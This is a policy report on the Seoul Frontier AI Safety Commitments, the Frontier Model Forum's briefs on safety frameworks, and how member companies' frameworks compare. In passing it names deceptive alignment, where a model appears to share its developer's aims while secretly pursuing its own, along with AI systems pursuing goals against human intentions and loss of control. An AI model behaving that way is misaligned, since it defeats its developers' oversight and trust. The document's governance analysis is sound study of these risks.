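# The Frontier Model Forum's safety framework briefs and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

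## What did AI companies promise in Seoul, and why did the Forum take up safety frameworks?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are eight voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. Sixteen AI companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the two-day AI Seoul Summit. The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea hosted the summit, six months after the first one at Bletchley Park. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Six of the sixteen belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit that AI companies fund to identify best practices for the safety of their most capable models. The Forum announced in August 2024 that it had begun work on what a safety framework should contain, and it published issue briefs on the subject in November 2024 and February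 2025.

### Safety frameworks before Seoul

A safety framework is a company's published plan for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most advanced models. The company names in advance the capabilities it would regard as dangerous, tests its models for them, and makes further development or release depend on having strong enough protections.

The idea goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was then called ARC Evals. It said a good policy should cover limits (what observations would show that it is unsafe to go on), protections, evaluation, response (whether the developer is prepared to pause) and accountability. In its worked example, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. The developer would then have to ensure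 that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. If the developer could not block the harmful use, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to protect them as well as it could and build no more models with such capabilities until its security was good enough.

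METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual. But it did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, and did not intend them to replace regulation.

Three companies had published policies of this kind by the time of the Seoul summit, and their designs differed. Anthropic (2023) released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sets AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels require stricter security and stricter demonstrations of safety, and Anthropic accepted that it would have to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet these requirements. OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, which grades a model from low to critical in cybersecurity,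 weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after mitigations (measures that lower risk), and develop it further only if it scored high or below.

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the pledge. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. The company planned to use early-warning tests to alert it before a model reached one of these levels, and then to apply a mitigation plan that took into account the balance of benefits and risks. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

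METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three documents and found that they shared many elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development and deployment. By its count, no other signatory had a detailed policy before the summit, so the Seoul pledge committed the remaining thirteen to writing one in under nine months.

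### The text of the pledge

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups the eight commitments under three outcomes.

| Outcome | No. | What signatories promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, assess and manage risks | I | Assess the risks of their models across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. |
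| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them. |
| | III | Explain how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. |
| | IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all. |
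| | V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and contribute to and take into account emerging best practice, international standards and science. |
| 2. Be accountable | VI | Adhere to commitments I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources. |
| 3. Be appropriately transparent | VII | Tell the public how they are implementing commitments I to VI, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets, and share further detail with trusted actors such as home governments. |
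| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. |

Commitments II and IV are the most important. A signatory agrees to decide at what point severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold, and give specific examples of situations that would exceed it. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". It may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment context, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. This flexibility suited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which could keep the different designs they already had, but it also left every company to set its own thresholds.

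Other wording is looser. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight commitments. Under commitment VII, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, and the company itself makes that judgment. Because commitment VIII includes the words "if at all", a company can comply by reporting that it involves no outsiders.

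The signatories' approaches to all three outcomes "may evolve" because the science is still developing, but the companies must explain any changes and their reasons in public updates. On a plain reading, a company could raise a threshold or drop a safeguard without breaking the pledge if it publicly explained the change.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a company whose best model has fallen well behind may have no models or systems that the commitments cover. The governments did not specify whether such a company still had to publish a framework.

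The companies promised to follow the eight commitments and to *demonstrate* that they had done so by publishing a framework, focused on severe risks, by the Paris summit. A framework is largely a statement of intentions. It can show what thresholds a company has chosen and what it plans to do when it reaches them, but it is much weaker evidence that the company has assigned the staff, run the tests or held back a model, which is the subject of commitment VI.

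Besides the numbered commitments, the companies affirmed a list of current best practices. These include red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses), guarding unreleased weights against insiders, rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

### Signatories and legal status

The first sixteen signatories included all six members of the Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other ten were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI brought the number to twenty. MLex (2025) reported their addition on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit was due to open. MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese, and until then Zhipu.ai had been the only Chinese company on the list.

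The commitments are voluntary, with no body assigned to judge compliance and no penalty for failing to comply. Home governments can advise on thresholds and receive confidential information, but the text gives them no power to enforce the commitments. A legal duty came later with California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

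### The case for the pledge and the early doubts

In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a "world first" for so many companies from different parts of the globe to accept the same commitments, and said this set a precedent for global standards. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the agreement to set out "red lines". Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, was pleased by the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany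 a voluntary commitment.

An earlier promise gave some reason for caution about the Seoul commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to government testing before release, but that, according to Politico, three of them had not done so by late April 2024. The magazine asked the UK technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

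One early criticism, which bore directly on Garfinkel's hope, was that few people were reading the existing frameworks closely or checking whether companies followed them. Public discussion tended to cover only which companies had a plan, so a nearly empty framework might go unnoticed. The pledge offers only partial protection against this. Commitment II calls for explanations and concrete examples, and a reader can check whether they are there. It is much harder to judge whether the thresholds are in the right place and the mitigations are strong enough, and the text contains no standard for doing so.

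The wording also drew criticism for leaving out internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. This matters because a developer might use a powerful model for its own AI research long before selling access to anyone. Commitment I covers the whole lifecycle and commitment IV covers development as well as deployment, so a careful company could read both as including internal use, but nothing obliges it to. In 2023, METR had explicitly listed internal use among the things a developer might have to forgo. The commitments also don't mention that a model might work against its developer's intentions.

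### The Forum and its members

Much therefore depended on what companies considered a good framework, and the Forum had a chance to influence that. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched it on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), listed its tasks as advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and supporting socially useful applications of AI.

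On the day the Forum launched, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...* (Confino, 2023) described it as a trade organisation and perhaps the first real AI lobby. According to its *Our mission* page, the Forum provides public benefits related to safety and does not lobby, although it is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the section for business leagues. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board. The founders had promised an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds. The 2024 version of *Our mission* still described a future advisory board with people from academia and civil society, but the current page describes only the operating board.

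The Frontier Model Forum is small compared with the companies behind it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* reports operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. It lists six board members, one from each company, and four of them work in policy or global affairs.

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria resemble the Seoul pledge. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, and show that its safety reviews may lead it to delay or suspend a deployment. It must also show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. The criteria do not mention thresholds or a halt to development, so a company could qualify for membership by committing to considerably less than it would promise in Seoul.

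Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, the day before the governments announced the pledge. When it welcomed them, the Forum said its members were sharing lessons and developing "shared understandings" of how frontier AI might endanger public safety. When the pledge came out, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, said it looked forward to helping "turn the commitments into practice".

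### The progress update of August 2024

The Forum set out its plan in a progress update of 29 August 2024. By then it had set up workstreams on biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems, safety evaluations and safety frameworks. It noted that all its members had signed the Seoul commitments and that signatories had to publish a framework before the Paris summit. It said it would develop shared understandings "around common elements of safety frameworks" and make them public. In the update, the Forum did not offer to write a standard or promise that members would follow whatever it published.

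The members had a practical reason to want such work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks to revise, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were not among the companies METR had found with detailed policies before the summit, and a little over five months remained. The pledge also provided a basis for the work, since under commitment V signatories contribute to emerging best practice and take it into account. Identifying best practice had been part of the Forum's job since its founding.

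The weakness of this arrangement is that companies that fund the Forum and sit on its board could help write the best practice they had promised to heed, and so set their own requirements. Commitment V also refers to international standards and science, which gave outside bodies grounds to contribute, but in the summer of 2024 neither offered much settled guidance on how to write a safety framework. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that three of the Forum's founders intend to launch a separate self-regulatory body by early 2027.

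## What did the Forum's briefs advise, and how closely did they follow the Seoul text?

On 8 November 2024, three months before the Paris summit, the Frontier Model Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (the Components brief), its advice on what a safety framework should contain. The brief is short, and its footnotes link each part of a framework to the Seoul commitments. The Forum drew on those commitments, the frameworks its members had already published and advice from experts.

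The Forum called the brief a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and a starting point for companies writing their own frameworks. It accepted that other approaches might also meet the Seoul commitments, so a company can depart from the brief without breaking the pledge. A company could also follow the brief closely and still fall short of the commitments, because the two texts differ in wording.

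### The five components

The Forum divides a framework into five components, and its footnotes match them to the commitments as follows.

| Component | What a framework should contain | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | The severe risks the company will manage, and how it will keep an accurate picture of them | I |
| Capability and risk thresholds | The points at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and at which its risks would be unacceptable without them | II |
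| Capability and risk assessments | How and when the company will check whether a model has reached a threshold | I, II |
| Risk mitigation | The safeguards planned for each threshold, and what the company will do if they are not ready | III, IV, V |
| Risk governance | How the company will ensure compliance, oversee the framework and update it | VI, VII, VIII |

The table includes all eight commitments but matches them to components only by subject, so a component does not necessarily cover everything in the commitments beside it. One footnote also cites commitment I for the sentence about taking input from trusted actors on thresholds, which is in commitment II.

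The Forum suggests that companies identify risks through threat modelling, a structured way of tracing how a model could cause harm, with help from specialists in each type of threat. The company would then set thresholds and give its reasons for them. Under mitigation, it would describe its security measures against theft of a dangerous model and its deployment measures against misuse by users, in as much detail as it can give without weakening them. It would also explain how it will keep checking that these measures are adequate.

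Assessment depends on good tests, which the Forum covered in two other briefs. One of them, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024), recommends consulting specialists, trying many wordings of a prompt because small changes can alter the result, and testing both the underlying model and the whole system with its safeguards. It also suggests publishing some test questions and keeping others private, so that outsiders can judge a test without all its questions ending up in the training data of later models.

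The second brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024), sorts tests by purpose. Maximal capability evaluations measure the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, and safeguard evaluations measure what harmful help it still gives afterwards. In an uplift study, researchers might ask two groups to complete steps in making a pathogen, one with the model and the other with only web search, and compare the results.

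In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed the five components again with little change, though it noted that companies still varied significantly in how they put them into practice.

### Where the brief is more specific

The Seoul commitments, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments published, refer to "severe risks" without naming any. In its Components brief, the Frontier Model Forum asks companies to analyse risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from cyberattacks. A company that wrote thresholds for cyberattacks and ignored biological weapons might defend its framework under the Seoul text, but it would have left out part of what the Forum recommends.

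The Forum mentioned systems with "increasingly autonomous capabilities" as a possible addition to the list, but said there was no broad consensus yet on what further risks to include. Some of its members already covered autonomy. OpenAI's 2023 framework included it, and METR had found thresholds for autonomous replication or automated AI research among the first published policies. Because six companies had to agree on the Forum's text, it was likely to cover less than the most extensive of their frameworks.

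The Forum's position changed within a few months. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in June 2025, found consensus "emerging" on including advanced autonomous behaviour, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions, or automating AI research and so leaving less time to deal with other risks. It also reported that every member's framework covered at least two of the three areas (weapons, cyber and autonomy), which still allowed a member to leave autonomy out.

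The Components brief is also more detailed about risk thresholds and the timing of assessments. Commitment II requires thresholds for intolerable risk, whereas the Forum also wants companies to say at what point a model needs stronger safeguards. The brief suggests repeating assessments at set increases in capability, such as twofold, fourfold and sixfold. Commitment I gives no interval, so one round of tests during a long training run might satisfy it.

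The Forum's intervals are hard to apply because they are based on capability. It is difficult to tell when a model has become twice as capable at biology, for example, and the Forum proposed no way of measuring this. The three early policies used a unit that is much easier to measure. According to METR, they required new tests after a significant rise in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. OpenAI, for instance, would test again whenever effective compute more than doubled.

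### Where the brief asks for less

The Frontier Model Forum asks for clear thresholds and a rationale, but not for the specific examples of intolerable risk that companies promised to give under commitment II.

Later frameworks show why examples would help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Amazon would act if a model gave an attacker "material" uplift, Microsoft if the uplift was "meaningful" and Google DeepMind if it was "sufficient". Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly" enhance or automate destructive attacks. The Forum acknowledged that such words leave room for developers' judgment and make companies harder to compare. A worked example would at least show outsiders what each company meant.

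The two texts also differ on who helps to set the thresholds. Under commitment II, thresholds should be set with input from trusted actors. The Forum instead asks companies to disclose, "as appropriate", how they received input from outside experts or governments. The Forum also omits the governments' call for thresholds to align with relevant international agreements.

On governance, the Forum says that frameworks "may" list the measures that ensure internal compliance, to the extent feasible and where other company documents do not already cover them. This is reasonably defensible, because commitment VI requires internal governance but does not say that the framework must describe it, and a company could publish the details elsewhere. But commitment VII requires public transparency about implementation, with some exceptions, so a company that published nothing about its internal governance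 would have trouble showing that it had kept its commitments.

The Forum's advice is even weaker on changes to a framework, which companies promised in Seoul to explain publicly. It recommends a process for making updates but only asks companies to "consider noting" when they will make important revisions public. A company could follow this advice without ever explaining why it had relaxed a threshold.

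The Forum treats outside scrutiny similarly. In a footnote, it quotes commitment VIII, on outsiders' role in assessing risks and compliance, but in the main text it asks how outsiders helped to *develop* the framework. It mentions external oversight of implementation separately, again with the qualifier "as appropriate".

The omissions don't release a signatory from the pledge, and they don't necessarily mean that the Forum rejects the missing items. They would matter if a company used the brief as a checklist, which would be natural because the Forum offered its list of core components to firms writing their first framework.

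### When the safeguards are not good enough

The difference in wording matters most in practice for commitment IV. Under it, a company develops and deploys a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below them, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government listed this promise among the three points at the top of its announcement.

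In the Components brief, the Frontier Model Forum says that a company without effective safeguards for a model above a threshold should commit to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has developed those safeguards. A table in the same brief gives a slightly different commitment, to "pause development or deployment to the public" if the risks remain too high after mitigation.

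Suppose a company's new model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, and users can easily bypass every safeguard the company tries. Under the wording in the table, the company could withhold the model from the public and keep training a stronger version, because it only has to pause one or the other. It could also supply the model privately to a few business customers. The phrase "such as" in the main text gives the company even more freedom, since it might decide that closer monitoring was appropriate action. Commitment IV rules out both the further training and the private supply for as long as the company judges that the risk would exceed its threshold.

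A careful company could read "deploy" in the Seoul text as including internal use of a model, but the Forum's phrase "public deployment" excludes internal use.

The gap may be smaller in practice than the wording suggests, because under both texts the company judges whether its own mitigations are sufficient. The Forum also seems to have meant its sentence to restate the Seoul text, since it called the commitment "a key requirement" of the pledge and said that all existing frameworks contained it.

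Those frameworks may explain the loose phrase "appropriate action such as", which is broad enough to include all three companies' responses. In the versions that METR excerpted, Anthropic would pause training, and OpenAI would continue only work that improved safety. If a Google DeepMind model set off an early warning before mitigations were ready, the company would either pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

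Some published policies nevertheless distinguish between development and deployment. Of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon's had conditions only for halting deployment, which satisfies the version of commitment IV in the Forum's table but is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text.

### Four kinds of threshold

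The Components brief left the choice between different kinds of threshold for later. On 7 February 2025 the Forum published *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (the Thresholds brief), which compares four kinds. The Forum cites *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which had already analysed three of them for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

**Compute thresholds** set the amount of training computation above which a model receives extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Developers can forecast training compute early, and models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms may make it possible to build a dangerous model with less compute, so a threshold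 can miss small, dangerous models. It can also burden evaluators with large models that are harmless. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter.

**Risk thresholds** define how much harm, at what probability, is too much. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Setting such a threshold is the most direct way to answer commitment II's question of when a severe risk becomes intolerable. A company that sets the limit in advance will also find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable.

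The main difficulty is estimating risk reliably. Aviation has plenty of data and well-understood failures, while frontier AI has little history and may fail in entirely new ways. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Someone must also decide how much risk the benefits justify. The Frontier Model Forum called for a multilateral discussion of this, whereas Koessler and colleagues thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate actors to set the limits.

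**Capability thresholds** specify abilities that might make a model unacceptably dangerous without mitigation. The Forum's example is giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for such abilities more easily than they can estimate the probability of an attack. But these thresholds may not account for context. For example, the same knowledge of pathogens is more worrying in a model anyone can download than in one only a few vetted scientists can use.

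**Outcome-based thresholds** start with the disasters a company wants to prevent. The Forum took this approach from the framework Meta had published four days earlier. The company describes scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause these disasters, then tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one. Focusing on a specific route to harm is meant to deal with capabilities that have both good and harmful uses. The Forum listed no drawback in 2025, but a year later it added in its cyber report that comprehensive and realistic scenarios can be hard to define and evaluate.

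Capability thresholds had become the most common kind because, according to the Forum, they are an effective compromise, closer to the actual risk than compute and easier to measure than risk itself. Precedent probably also helped, since all three early policies used them. For cyber risks, five of the six members had capability thresholds in January 2026 and Meta had outcome-based ones. The two kinds can be very similar in content. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers a model that automates entire cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, and one of Meta's covers the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network.

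Koessler and colleagues recommended using the types of threshold together. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would take a model past that limit, and rely mainly on those capabilities when making decisions. The Forum's Thresholds brief also preferred capability thresholds, but it did not ask companies to set a risk limit first, and it left the use of several types together as an open question. Without the risk limit, the public can see which capabilities will make a company act, but not how much risk it is willing to accept. The 2026 cyber report suggested a different combination, in which developers could use compute to select models for attention, then compare each with a reference model to see whether its relevant capabilities had materially changed.

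Capability thresholds also fit awkwardly with commitment IV, which makes further development and deployment depend on the risk that remains after mitigation. A filter that blocks harmful requests lowers the risk, but the model keeps the capability. A company therefore needs a separate criterion for whether its safeguards are good enough, but in the Components brief the Forum said only that frameworks "may" include one. The Forum gave this more attention in June 2025, when it described frameworks as typically using two thresholds in sequence. If a model reaches the first, an "enabling capability threshold", the company considers stronger safeguards. It then uses the second to judge whether the model with those safeguards is safe enough to deploy or train further.

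That judgment depends on what the company compares its model with. It could use a fixed standard, such as the level of risk in 2023, or count only the risk its model adds to what existing tools, including competitors' models, already make possible. The Forum warned that a fixed standard could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also warned that counting only the added risk could lead to "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk, none crosses a threshold, and the total keeps growing.

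## What did Forum members publish around the Paris summit, and did it meet the pledge?

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had a safety framework by March 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had one when they signed the Seoul commitments, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon wrote their first afterward. The members did well on the promise to publish but less well on the promise to halt a model they cannot make safe. Amazon never fully adopted the second promise, and Anthropic made its version conditional on what competitors do.

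### The frameworks in force at the summit

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit opened. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta presented the framework as fulfilling the commitment made in Seoul. Google DeepMind dates the second version of its framework to 4 February. METR (2025) compared twelve frameworks in March, including Microsoft's and Amazon's first, so both companies met the deadline or missed it by a few weeks at most.

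Anthropic had revised its policy well before the summit. According to its log of updates, version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and the next version on 31 March 2025. OpenAI was still using its beta version of December 2023, which was five months older than the pledge, and didn't replace it until 15 April 2025. The beta version was enough to meet the deadline because the pledge required a published framework but not a new one.

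The table compares the versions in force at the summit. The column on halting relies on METR's comparisons of 2024 and 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Member and version | Risk areas | Thresholds and response | What it can halt | Oversight and changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.0 (October 2024) | CBRN weapons, automated AI research | Capability thresholds, each with a required standard of safeguards | Development and deployment | A Responsible Scaling Officer; outside experts comment on assessments; public log of changes |
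| Google DeepMind, 2.0 (February 2025) | Misuse, deceptive alignment | Critical Capability Levels; mitigations when a model reaches one | Development and deployment | Intends to explore oversight by boards or outsiders; expects to update |
| OpenAI, beta (December 2023) | Cyber, CBRN weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Four risk levels; after mitigation, deploys at medium or below and develops at high or below | Development and deployment | Intends to explore oversight by boards or outsiders; calls the framework a "living document" |
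| Meta, 1.1 (February 2025) | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons | Outcome-based; moderate, high and critical levels | Development and deployment | Outside experts help "as necessary"; expects to refine the framework |
| Microsoft, first version | CBRN weapons, cyber, advanced autonomy | Four capability levels, which inform mitigations and deployment | Development and deployment | Mentions a senior risk role without detail; has an update policy |
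| Amazon, first version | CBRN weapons, cyber, automated AI research | Critical Capability Thresholds; the development team applies safeguards | Deployment only | Has provisions for accountability and updates |

Google DeepMind's framework covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing its own. The Seoul text does not mention this danger. Meta's framework was the narrowest of the six and dealt only with people misusing a model.

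### The three new frameworks

The catastrophes Meta wants to prevent include the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small group gains the scientific and practical ability to complete complex laboratory work. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, the model has reached the critical threshold and Meta will stop developing it. The high and moderate thresholds depend on how much a model helps someone towards the scenario.

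The company also considers a model's benefits and argues that releasing models openly improves safety because outsiders can test them. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so its decision before release matters more than it would for a model it keeps on its servers.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended Meta for fulfilling its commitments but criticised its framework for covering only misuse when experts expected AI agents, which act with little supervision, to become a major trend. It also objected to the word "uniquely" in the framework's threshold, because Meta might argue that its model did not "uniquely" enable an attack if a competitor's model could help with the same one.

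Microsoft's framework is easier to follow because it defines each level by who gets help and with what. For CBRN weapons, a low-risk model gives no more than public information. A medium-risk model gives some help to someone with a doctorate in a related field who is developing a known threat. A high-risk model meaningfully helps such an expert develop a new threat, or someone with a general scientific education develop a known one. A critical-risk model meaningfully helps an expert develop a *highly dangerous* new threat, or makes it significantly easier for a person with little skill to develop a known one.

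These descriptions come close to the concrete examples that companies promised under commitment II. They still depend on words such as "some" and "meaningful", so two careful evaluators could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model was medium or high. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science is developing.

Amazon's framework has a single Critical Capability Threshold for each risk area. The CBRN threshold concerns a model that could guide malicious actors in developing CBRN weapons. Once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards".

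Amazon's framework has no condition for halting development, so if a model crossed the weapons threshold halfway through training, Amazon could keep making it more capable while looking for safeguards, as long as it did not deploy the model. This is the clearest gap between commitment IV and any member's framework at the time of the summit.

### How members compared with other signatories

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Six of the twelve were not Forum members: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not produced a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework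 for AI that runs on its devices.

All six members published a framework, compared with six of the fourteen other signatories. Three of the members had policies from before the pledge, but the other three all published one too. The numbers are small, though, and the members differ from the other signatories in other ways. They include some of the world's largest companies, and the Forum already required them to disclose guidelines for managing risk. Two of the companies without a framework, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the pledge only days before the deadline.

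The count was already twelve in March 2025, shortly after the summit, so the signatories that had not published by then still had not done so nine months later. Some may have believed their models were too far behind the most advanced ones for the commitments to apply.

### How good were the frameworks?

METR records whether a framework contains an element, such as a halting condition, and warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. The most detailed study of the frameworks' quality is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored all twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

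Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best practice from all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
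| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. Each of these practices was already in at least one company's commitments, so it is harder to argue that the low scores only reflect what is possible at this stage. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries instead of waiting for advances in AI research.

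Commitment II, the core of the Seoul commitments, requires companies to decide when a severe risk becomes intolerable, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving any condition that an outsider could check. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had yet identified, and their measures against losing control of an AI system were mostly plans for research.

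Oversight was weak as well. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer. Microsoft mentioned a related role, and the other four members scored zero. Seven of the twelve frameworks had nothing on internal audit. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision.

The researchers accepted that low scores may be natural in a field that lacks other industries' decades of practice. Their scoring involved judgment, and it measured whether a document contained a commitment, not whether the company acts on it. The criteria are also much more demanding than the Seoul text. A company could keep the pledge and still score poorly, so the 18% figure does not measure compliance. However, vague thresholds do make compliance hard to judge, because nobody outside the company can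 tell when it has passed one.

### Revisions since the summit

The pledge allows companies to change their frameworks if they explain the changes publicly. Four of the six members have since made major revisions. METR's list shows no update to Microsoft's or Amazon's first framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came first. This second version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer covers persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with that risk by restricting political uses in its terms of service and watching for violations. OpenAI previously would not release any model above medium risk, but Fortune reported that it would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, or a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar.

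The change for high-risk models is smaller than it looks, because the old limit applied to the risk after mitigation, whereas the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI asks whether its safeguards are sufficient. The clause about rivals does loosen the framework, because another company's recklessness does not make a model safer. OpenAI did publish an explanation, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which described a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for reducing them.

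In a post on the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said the company was expanding the risks it covered. METR's comparison shows that these now included harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomed stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It called the new governance section thin and said the framework still relied on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

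Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta described the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous", and in several ways it is. It adds loss of control to the risks. A model now reaches the high threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which leaves less room to argue that a competitor's model is just as dangerous. Two named executives are responsible for the decisions, and Meta will publish a report on the risks of each major release.

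Meta did change the halting clause, though. It had promised to stop development at the critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. The heading for that threshold is now "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta will continue only if safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The effect may be much the same, since Meta still can't continue developing a model without adequate safeguards. But the table of thresholds alone allows development if the risks are "within acceptable levels", so anyone who reads only the table has to trust Meta to decide what is acceptable.

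### Anthropic's conditional pause

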